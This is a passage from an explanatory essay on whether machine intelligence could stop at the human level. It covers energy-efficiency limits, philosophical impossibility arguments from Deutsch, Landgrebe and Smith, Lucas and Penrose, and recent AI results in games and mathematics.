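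1. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins and k is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing one bit therefore costs at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
2. The brain uses about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second. This would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.
3. Carlsmith, in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, thinks that 10¹⁵ basic arithmetical operations a second are more likely than not enough to do what the brain does.
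4. So the brain uses enough energy for about 7 million erasures (7 × 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵) for each operation.

A cruder estimate of the brain's activity gives a similar number. If 86 billion neurons each sent one pulse a second to 10,000 others, the brain would send about 9 × 10¹⁴ signals a second. This figure is probably too high, since many neurons have far fewer connections.

The figure of 7 million does not mean that someone could build a brain that needs 7 million times less energy. One reason is that a single arithmetic operation may erase many bits. If it erased 100, the gap would shrink to 70,000.

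The AI writer Jacob Cannell thinks the real gap is much smaller still. In *Brain Efficiency*, he distinguishes several kinds of efficiency, including energy, space, speed and how much a system learns from each observation. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, his main claim is that the brain is at a physical frontier for speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, which would mean that no design could improve one of these without worsening another.

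Cannell argues that the Landauer minimum applies only to extremely slow and unreliable erasures. A device needs an energy barrier to protect a bit from random heat. If the barrier is n times kT ln 2, the chance that heat pushes the bit over it on any one attempt is roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 2 when n is 1 and about 1 in 10¹⁵ when n is 50, so Cannell multiplies the minimum by about 50. He adds that the connections between neurons do a kind of multiplication and addition, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch, and that sending signals along wires uses most of the energy. If the arithmetic needed 1,000 times as much energy (an invented figure), the corrections for reliability and arithmetic would together reduce the gap from 7 million to about 140, before counting the wires.

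*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's analysis. A device needs a high barrier to store a bit reliably, but in principle it can recover most of the energy when it lowers the barrier. Yudkowsky, who had put the brain's energy use about a million times above the limit, also asks why neurons need to pump thousands of charged atoms in and out to send one pulse. A computer might even avoid most erasures of information through reversible computing, which uses steps that a machine can run backwards. The engineer Michael Frank discusses this approach in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020). Cannell doubts that such computers will ever be practical at room temperature.

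The dispute is technical enough that one reader, who was impressed by Cannell's analysis but couldn't assess it, offered a prize for checking it (*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*). Cannell is right that the Landauer minimum alone is a poor guide to what engineers can build. His claim that no practical design could do much better than the brain is harder to defend, because machines don't have to work at body temperature, grow from a single cell or get rid of heat through blood, as brains do.

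### Does efficiency limit ability?

Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, machines could still surpass us. Efficiency is how much thinking a system gets from each watt, and a machine can use more watts. Cannell argues that if the brain is already near the practical limits, progress should slow once machines match it, because they will have little room left for rapid gains in efficiency.

A machine with human abilities that was a thousand times less efficient than a brain would need 20 kilowatts instead of 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, which is less than most skilled workers earn, though the machine itself would cost much more. In the discussion of the prize, Cannell calculates that all the power the world produces, which he puts at just under 5 terawatts, could run at most 250 million such machines. He thinks the supply of chips is a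 much tighter limit at present.

Energy therefore limits how many such machines people can run, and how large each can be, long before it prevents them from running one. A one-gigawatt data centre could run 50,000 of them, or perhaps one machine 50,000 times as large.

A defender of the limit claim could still reply that a larger machine would not be much more intelligent. Neither the Landauer limit nor the efficiency of the brain settles this important question. Genewein and colleagues warn that just giving a search program more computing power fails on almost every realistic problem, and that most breakthroughs come from finding better ways to search. Returns could also diminish steeply without reaching zero. If ability rose by one point each time power increased tenfold, going from 20 watts to 20 megawatts would add six points. That could be a slight improvement or a huge one, depending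 on what each point allows a machine to do.

### What could stop machines from improving?

The philosopher Toby Ord separates several kinds of ceiling that people often treat as one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies what happens if AI systems help to design their successors, and expects that something would eventually stop the growth. He lists six possibilities:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could lose an unfair game.
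- Resources may run out. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best program that could run on the same computer.
- Training data may lack important information, especially about things that people can't easily put into words.
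- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop progress before any of the other limits matter.

The first two limits apply to any machine, while the others may apply only to a particular technology. If silicon chips stopped improving at the human level, for example, we could conclude that silicon was a poor material for going further, but engineers might still succeed with another technology.

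Ord also describes a limit on how fast machines can improve. Each round of improvement takes time, from seconds for small changes to the software around an AI model to decades for a new way of making chips. If these times can't fall below some minimum, growth will be slower than the most dramatic forecasts, but it can continue past the human level.

Ord illustrates how growth might level off with a standard formula in which ability A grows at a rate of kA − kA²/K, where k sets the initial speed and K is the ceiling. The second term slows growth by a fraction A/K. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the present level, growth is only 0.1 per cent slower than it would be without a ceiling, which is too little to notice. If the ceiling is twice the present level, growth is half as fast as it would be without one. A marked slowdown could therefore be a sign that a ceiling is close, but steady growth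 is little evidence of how high a distant ceiling is. Ord points out that the evidence would also depend on the choice of scale, so it would be less clear in practice.

Training data is the most plausible cause of a ceiling near the human level, because current models learn largely from what people have written. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. They suggest that machines might then learn from simulations and from their own attempts to solve problems. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Such a ceiling is therefore less likely in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, than in politics or literary criticism, where even experts may not recognise an answer better than their own.

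## Are there principled reasons why no machine could surpass the human mind?

Several philosophers and scientists argue that some obstacles to more intelligent machines would remain whatever engineers built, even if better data or a new kind of chip removed others. They start from premises about explanation, complexity, logic or living tissue, and infer that humans have some ability that machines can't match or can't exceed. These are different limits, because a machine that can't exceed us might still become our equal.

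### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any being could understand. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes the main passages. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A brain is a universal computer. It can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
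2. People can add speed and memory when they need them, as they have long done with pencil and paper and now do with computers.
3. So if an alien or a machine could understand something that people could never understand, the reason would have to be something other than speed or memory.
4. There is no such reason, because the world is explicable. Believing in a realm that only superhumans can explain is like believing in myths about gods.

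The astrophysicist Martin Rees speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Perhaps another being could have a special organ for thoughts that we can't have. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that any special part of a brain affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and chemical changes could do the same job. People could then add that device to their own brains.

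Even if this argument is correct, machines could be much faster than we are and remember much more. Deutsch's example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With twenty cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ different trips. A person checking one trip a second would take almost two billion years to check them all, while a computer checking a billion a second would take about two years. For Deutsch, the person and the computer have the same range, because each could finish with enough time. So a machine could greatly outperform humans at nearly every task, and therefore be superintelligent, without understanding anything we couldn't eventually understand.

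Deutsch starts with a claim about running programs but draws a conclusion about understanding. He guesses that an ape's brain could hold a fully human intellect if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. If he is right, apes already have good enough hardware and still can't do science. So a universal explainer also needs the right program, and a brain that could run any program might never come up with that one.

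Deutsch replies that the ability to explain arrived in humans in a "jump to universality", with no partial form. Patel describes a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, as if testing a theory. If cats have a limited kind of creativity, ours might have limits too. Deutsch attributes such behavior to very sophisticated genetic programs that work even in unfamiliar surroundings, and he doesn't count it as creativity. That may be true of cats, but it doesn't show that human creativity is unlimited. Deutsch calls it a guess that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and admits that we can explain little about how such abilities arise.

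The fourth step also seems too quick, because the world could be explicable to some beings and not to others. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, for example, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch can reply that chimpanzees, unlike us, don't explain anything at all, but this again relies on the jump.

Even if Deutsch is right about the jump, a lack of speed or memory can limit understanding. Einstein reportedly said, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." One participant in the online discussion notes that the pencil helped because the important ideas ended up in Einstein's head. Someone could write out every step of an enormous calculation and still have no idea what it meant. Deutsch proposes that we speed up our own thinking with the same technology that makes machines fast. This could work, but the mind that understands would then be partly a machine, and we would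 have to decide whether it still counts as human.

### Are some truths closed to human minds?

Other thinkers reject Deutsch's conclusion by arguing that humans can't understand some truths. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks we should expect to have similar limits, because we are also animals with a particular kind of brain.

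The philosopher Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness in 1989. We learn about our experiences through introspection and about neurons through our senses, and neither reveals what the other does. McGinn concluded that the link between them is a natural property of the brain, but that we may be unable to form any concept of it. This answers Deutsch's comparison with myths, since McGinn attributes the mystery to the limits of human concepts and not to anything supernatural.

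In *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, Walker quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If our inborn nature restricts the concepts we can acquire, there will be thoughts we can't think. Nobody would take seriously an argument that spiders must be able to understand the true science, and Fodor sees no reason to treat humans differently.

This argument depends on treating humans as one more animal, and Deutsch denies that we are like other animals in the relevant way. The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a different objection. If other beings had thoughts entirely beyond ours, we couldn't translate their language, so we would have no good reason to call it a language. Walker replies that Davidson set aside cases where translation fails in only one direction. An adult can translate everything a five-year-old says into adult speech, but can't put all adult speech into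 words the child would understand. Similarly, a more intelligent being might be able to translate everything we say while we could translate only part of what it says, and that part would give us plenty of evidence that it had a language.

Nobody can settle the dispute by giving an example of a truth that humans can't understand, because stating it would require understanding it. There could still be indirect evidence. If a machine kept correctly predicting the results of new experiments from a theory that no person could learn, even with years of teaching and every available aid, that would count against Deutsch's view. The 60,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a weaker case, because a person could check any single step, though people lack the time and memory to take in the whole.

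Chomsky's and McGinn's views don't support a ceiling on machines at the human level. If we can't grasp some truths because of how our brains evolved, a machine with a different design might be able to. Its builders wouldn't have to understand those truths first, just as the programmers of chess engines don't have to play better than their engines. But a machine might also be unable to grasp the same truths, or others that we can understand. Walker suggests testing whether a larger brain could grasp things we can't by engineering a primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres, but accepts that size alone might not be enough.

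### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general at all. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was leaving Meta, called our belief in our own generality "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they lack the memory to search many lines of play.

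Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he described brains as approximate Turing machines (idealised universal computers) that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

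A few months later, LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that what a brain could learn with unlimited resources is irrelevant. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they don't notice the ones they can't handle.

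Some rules may be too complex for a person to learn. Suppose a rule gives a verdict for every possible set of answers to 50 yes-or-no questions, and the verdicts follow no pattern. To learn the rule, a person would have to memorise 2⁵⁰ verdicts, or about 10¹⁵. This is more than the number of connections in the human brain, even if each neuron has 10,000 connections. Ten more questions would multiply the number of verdicts by about a thousand. However, machines have finite memory too, and people rarely need to learn rules without any pattern.

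LeCun is right about what people can do in practice, and Hassabis may be right about what a brain could do with unlimited resources. Because both claims can be true, much of their disagreement is about which of these abilities to call "general". Hassabis's claim supports the first step of Deutsch's argument, but not the further claim that a brain can come up with every explanation.

LeCun's view also shows that a person can doubt that human intelligence is very general and still expect a great deal from machines. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They want researchers to aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They see human specialisation as a reason not to treat the human level as either the goal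 or the limit.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about machines. They argued in a 2022 book that no machine will ever have general intelligence like ours. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated the argument in October 2026:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
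2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can do only what a mathematical model tells it to do.
4. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour that makes humans intelligent.

They support the second step mainly by arguing that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will get about the same average as 6,000 people who each roll a die once.

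Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how a process can fail to be ergodic. In each round, a player's wealth is equally likely to grow by a factor of 1.5 or shrink by a factor of 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. A typical player therefore loses about 5 per cent a round, since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949. These are the results for players who start with $100:

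| Rounds | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of the median player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | About $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players account for the high average. After 100 rounds, only about 14 per cent of players have more than they started with. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge any one player's likely result.

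A machine learning program is guaranteed to do well on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples it learned from, meaning that the same kinds of case occur with the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that break this condition, so no collection of past examples can be adequate.

The gamble illustrates ergodicity well, but mathematics can model it. Its odds never change, and anyone who knows them can calculate the figures in the table. A program could also learn the odds from past rounds. Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems are much less regular than the gamble. But a lack of ergodicity is not enough to support their argument, so it has to rest on the claim that the world keeps changing in ways no model can capture.

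### Does the complexity argument prove too much?

Humans also learn from a past that differs from the future. People who grew up before the internet had no examples of it to learn from as children, but could still learn to use it as adults. Humans couldn't cope with a changing world either if doing so required an adequate model of it. If people manage with partial models and quick corrections, a machine might too.

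Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to such changes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But they don't explain what the brain does that a machine couldn't. As strict materialists, they can't appeal to an immaterial soul. They claim that we can never know the relevant equations and a brain's exact starting state, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if we did.

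Deutsch also proposed the principle that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If this is true, a computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is only a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. They are right that this makes an exact copy hopeless in practice. They add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one possible course of events and wouldn't predict an open environment. But the same is true of a person, so a perfect simulation would be as intelligent as the person it simulated.

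They also reject an argument from the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. They point out that the theorems don't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligence is a fixed function. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theorems prove that AGI is possible, but it is not evidence that AGI is impossible.

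### Does surpassing a mind require a model of it?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) questions whether engineers need to reproduce a human mind. He distinguishes emulation, which gets the same results by the same steps, from simulation, which gets the same results by any steps. In his view, AGI needs only simulation. Since people vary in intelligence, a machine also has to reach only somewhere in the human range, without copying any particular person.

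Rapaport (2023), in a draft of the same paper, compares the complexity argument to saying that we can't reach the Moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough. We can get there by rocket instead. This objection is even stronger when applied to surpassing humans, because a perfect model of a human would only be as good as a human. Chess engines, for example, beat Carlsen without modeling his brain.

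Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are asking for perfection. They say mathematics can't model even a parrot finding food in an unfamiliar situation. They also argue that intelligence requires the whole system to work, since intoxication or disease in part of the brain can impair thinking. But if damage to one part stops a machine, that doesn't show that every machine needs that part. Electric cars, for example, run without the fuel pump that a petrol car needs.

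*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* objects that people built the internet and the global economy without being able to model either accurately. One reader replies that the obstacle is data rather than understanding, since no set of examples could represent all of human intelligence. This version of the argument is better, but it still assumes that a machine has to become intelligent by imitating examples of human behaviour. Natural selection produced brains without a model of a brain or any examples to copy.

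Rapaport also distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". Mathematicians have proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about complex systems. They have good evidence that current mathematics can't model such systems fully, and their book cites famous physicists who doubted that a new kind of mathematics would change this. But those doubts don't rule it out, since hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined the calculus that their descendants invented.

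Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines will fail whenever they meet sequences of words or symbols that were absent from their training data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in no machine's training data, because nobody had found one. This counts against the prediction as stated, but they could reasonably reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is not a complex system. A better test of their view would be whether a machine could cope for years with changing and unfamiliar situations, such as running a school or negotiating a peace.

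### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved thirty years earlier. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer could check. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

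Lucas argued as follows:

1. Any machine that does mathematics is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, the machine can't prove the system's own sentence G.
3. A human can see that G is true.
4. So the human can do something that the machine can't. Since this works for any machine, no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that human understanding must depend on some physical process that no computer can simulate, and suggested looking for it in the physics that connects quantum theory and gravity.

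Critics usually attack the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G itself is true, the human has to know that the system is consistent. We may be confident about a simple system, but a system that captured everything a mathematician can prove would be enormously complicated. If our minds worked like such a system, we would have no way to establish that it was consistent. Even experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building one for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it.

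Lucas replied that people are basically consistent, because they give up contradictions when they notice them. But a machine could do this too, and trying to be consistent doesn't prove that anyone is. Penrose focused on the methods that mathematicians consider beyond doubt. His argument doesn't rule out that these methods follow a reliable algorithm that no mathematician could recognise or prove reliable.

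Humans also have blind spots like the machine's. For example, Lucas would contradict himself by asserting "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't show that everyone else is more intelligent than he is. Turing had made a related point in 1950. A person might outdo one machine at a time by finding a question it can't answer, but this would not outdo all machines at once, since another machine might answer it.

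If Lucas's argument worked, it would show only that machines can't match humans at recognising certain mathematical truths. Lean, for example, is based on a formal system and has its own unprovable sentence G, but AlphaProof still used it to prove three of the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A machine that could never see the truth of its own G might still be better than any person at mathematics and everything else.

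### Does human-like thought need human-like tissue?

In his essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly accepts that any computer could carry out human thinking with unlimited time and memory, but he objects that both are limited in real computers. Different materials are good at different operations, so two machines built very differently won't think in the same way at the same speed. Kelly concludes that the only way to get very human-like thought is to run it on very human-like wet tissue. He adds that growing such tissue would be expensive, and that we can already make a human in nine months.

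Kelly is right that speed matters. Someone who takes a year to work out that a car is coming has not really done the same thing as a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine built from another material may be fast enough to make up for the extra work of imitation. Suppose a neuron takes a thousandth of a second for each step, and a circuit needs 1,000 steps to imitate one of them. A circuit that performs a billion steps a second could keep up with 1,000 neurons, and 86 million such circuits could keep up with all the neurons in a human brain.

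These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much detail a good imitation of the brain would need. Kelly would be right if the extra work grew extremely fast with the size of the brain, as it does with the size of a quantum computer simulated on an ordinary computer. But there is little evidence that brains depend on quantum computing, so how much computing power it would take to imitate one is still an open engineering question.

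Even if Kelly is right, his argument limits how similar a machine's thinking can be to ours, not how good it can be. He expects large silicon machines to have complex, unhuman minds that solve problems we can't. His argument would limit machine intelligence only if combined with the mechanism claim, that real intelligence has to work as ours does, and Kelly rejects that claim. The first entry in his list of superior minds that people might build is a mind like a human's but faster. He calls it the easiest to imagine, although by his own argument it would be one of the hardest to build in silicon.

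His argument also sets no limit on how capable living tissue could be. If people could grow artificial brains from human neurons, they might make one larger than ours or connect several together. Such a brain would have the right material for human-like thought and could still surpass a human.

### Could machines match humans without exceeding them?

The four arguments would have different consequences if they were sound:

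| Basis of the argument | Could a machine match humans? | Could a machine exceed humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal explainers | Yes | In speed and memory, but not in what it could eventually understand |
| Complex systems | Not in general intelligence | Only at narrower tasks |
| Gödel's theorem | Not at recognising certain mathematical truths | At everything else |
| Human-like tissue | Not at human-like thinking, unless it used similar tissue | At many other kinds of thinking |

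Only Deutsch's argument allows machines to become our equals but implies that, in some respect, they could not exceed us. It is also the only one that would make the human level a maximum for every possible mind, including those of aliens and our descendants. The arguments from complexity and from Gödel's theorem are about machines, so they are compatible with a more intelligent biological species.

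A person who doubts that machines could surpass us can't simply combine these arguments. Deutsch thinks we are universal because our brains are computers, and Penrose thinks our understanding goes beyond anything a computer could do. Evidence for either view would be evidence against the other. Landgrebe and Smith also reject the principle of physical simulation that Deutsch proposed. Deutsch himself expects that a machine could be a person.

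## Does machine performance stop near the human level in practice?

If the human level were a real limit, results so far would show machines improving until they were about as good as the best humans, and then progress slowing or stopping. The same pattern would appear in many unrelated tasks and with machines of different designs, and extra computing power would make little difference.

Other patterns are easy to mistake for this one. A machine that still does worse than people has not reached the human level, so its failures can't show that it will stop there. If a machine matches people, it may soon surpass them. Progress that stopped at the level of a typical person, or even one expert, would not support the limit claim either, because that claim concerns the best anyone can do. It therefore matters whether a study compares a machine with a typical person, an expert or a large group.

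### Three kinds of task

For some tasks, the best possible result is known. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, probably the best human player ever, lost only a handful of games in 45 years, so a machine could hardly play better than he did. When he played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. Even a perfect machine would have drawn most of its games against him, so progress would have seemed to stop at the human level.

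Chance limits performance on other tasks, such as forecasting. A common measure of a forecaster's error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Suppose a party has a 60 per cent chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster says 60 per cent and scores 0.24 on average, while someone who says 70 per cent scores 0.25. No forecaster, however intelligent, can average less than 0.24. It would take about 400 such forecasts to reliably detect the difference between the two forecasters.

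Many tasks have no known upper limit on performance. For example, nobody knows the hardest theorem a mind could prove, or how good a medicine could be.

| Kind of task | Example | If machines levelled off with the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Known perfect score | Draughts | The best humans may already be nearly perfect |
| Limited by chance | Forecasting an election | The best humans may already know nearly all that anyone could |
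| No visible top | Proving theorems | Something may be stopping machines at the human level |

Machine performance could stop near the human level in draughts or election forecasting without intelligence in general being limited to that level. The best tests for a general limit are therefore tasks with no apparent maximum performance.

### Board games

Chess and Go have perfect strategies in theory, but nobody knows them, and the best humans turned out to be far from perfect. Chess programs took about forty years to cross most of the human range, and they kept improving after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish, a leading engine, is now rated around 3,600, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. These ratings aren't strictly comparable, because engines are rated on games against each other. But if the real gap were 700 points, the engine would be expected to score about 98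 per cent of the points in a match, using the standard formula 1/(1 + 10^(−700/400)).

In Go, the first programs of the late 1960s could beat only absolute beginners, and it took almost fifty years for one to beat the best humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating the world's top-ranked player in only 19 months, between October 2015 and May 2017. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

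These comparisons were with the best individual experts, and progress did not slow down at their level. But a program that is better than every human on average can still have weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a trick that another program had discovered.

### New results in mathematics

Board games may be a special case, because they have fixed rules and a small set of possible moves. Mathematics is a harder test. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, and he conjectured that no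 arrangement could do much better. For large enough n, he thought, the number of pairs would always be below any fixed power of n greater than 1, such as n^1.001. The model found arrangements that beat one such power, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the power can be n^1.014.

OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and was trying it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nobody helped the model once it had the question. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and gave their views in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). Noga Alon believes that everyone working in the field had thought about the problem. The model is therefore being compared with a large group of people over almost 80 years, though not a well-organised one. Thomas Bloom points out that most people had probably tried to prove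 the conjecture, because Erdős believed it.

In July an AI system called Claude Fable helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture says that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. The counterexample turns three numbers (x, y, z) into three others. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the starting point can't be worked out from the result. Part of this can be checked by hand. The last number in the result is given by 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which for the second point is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

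Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. The conjecture dates from 1939, so the comparison is again with generations of mathematicians. However, a person was involved, as the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The conjecture also remains open in two dimensions.

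In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Roughly, the conjecture says that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data usually can't do so with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Specialists had failed for years to settle the question. The system found the proof on the third day of its run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson reports on his blog that experts have since read and understood the proof.

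The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed later that month and also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. It is a less clean comparison between machines and humans than the unit distance result, because Levent Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted this work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof shows that an expert working with a machine could do what mathematicians without one had failed to do for 167 years, but it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

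These results are strong evidence against a human limit in mathematical problem-solving, but they don't show that machines are better than mathematicians at everything mathematicians do. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made this point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

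The medallists are right that a proof nobody understands leaves mathematicians with most of their work still to do. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems, and even this relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. But the lack of a readable proof may partly reflect the proof's length and what people have asked machines to do, so it doesn't show that machines are unable to explain one. Understanding is also harder to score than proof, so we have much less evidence about whether machines are approaching a limit there.

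### The abstraction barrier

People might still have supplied the essential ideas where they didn't supply the proof. Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible obstacle called the abstraction barrier. Machines learn mainly from what people have written, so they may recombine human concepts without forming fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, a member of the group, argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because something that has experiences must first connect symbols to the physical world.

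Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with all of it written before Newton. The model would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, and they think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, today's models may be quickly approaching the edge of human knowledge but unable to go far beyond it. This limit might keep any single AI system at about the human level, except in speed and memory, although large groups of systems could still achieve much more.

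The thought experiment seems plausible, but it sets a very high standard. No individual educated before Newton would have reached general relativity either. That took many people more than two centuries, and they had new instruments and experiments to learn from. A fairer test would compare the model with one person who had read the same books, or give a large group of models laboratories and a long time to work.

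The recent mathematical results fit the barrier in one respect, because several of them combine existing ideas. The unit distance proof uses tools from algebraic number theory, some of them from the 1960s. Erdős's grid treats points as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that produce many more pairs at the same distance. As Bloom describes it in Alon and colleagues, a person would have needed to:

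- spend a lot of time on the problem;
- try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed;
- expect other number systems to be useful; and
- know enough about a separate branch of mathematics to find the right ones.

Few people met all four conditions. Bloom credits the model's success to "superhuman levels of patience" and wide technical knowledge. He thinks proving the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, while finding the counterexample did not.

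Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how much new thinking a proof needs by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could work out the rest. For the unit distance problem, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the best known construction". If a list takes k yes-or-no choices to write down, someone without it could search through all 2ᵏ possible lists. That is about a thousand lists if k is 10, but about a trillion if k is 40. A machine can therefore find proofs that need few hints by trying many lists, but as more hints are needed, the number of possible lists soon becomes too large to search.

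Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs only a short list. He thinks Guth and Katz's proof of a related conjecture, which people found without AI, would need a much longer one. If he is right, AI may have an advantage only in certain kinds of problem. But Gowers bets that progress in AI mathematics is "not about to reach a plateau", and that AI will soon also become good at building theories and asking interesting questions.

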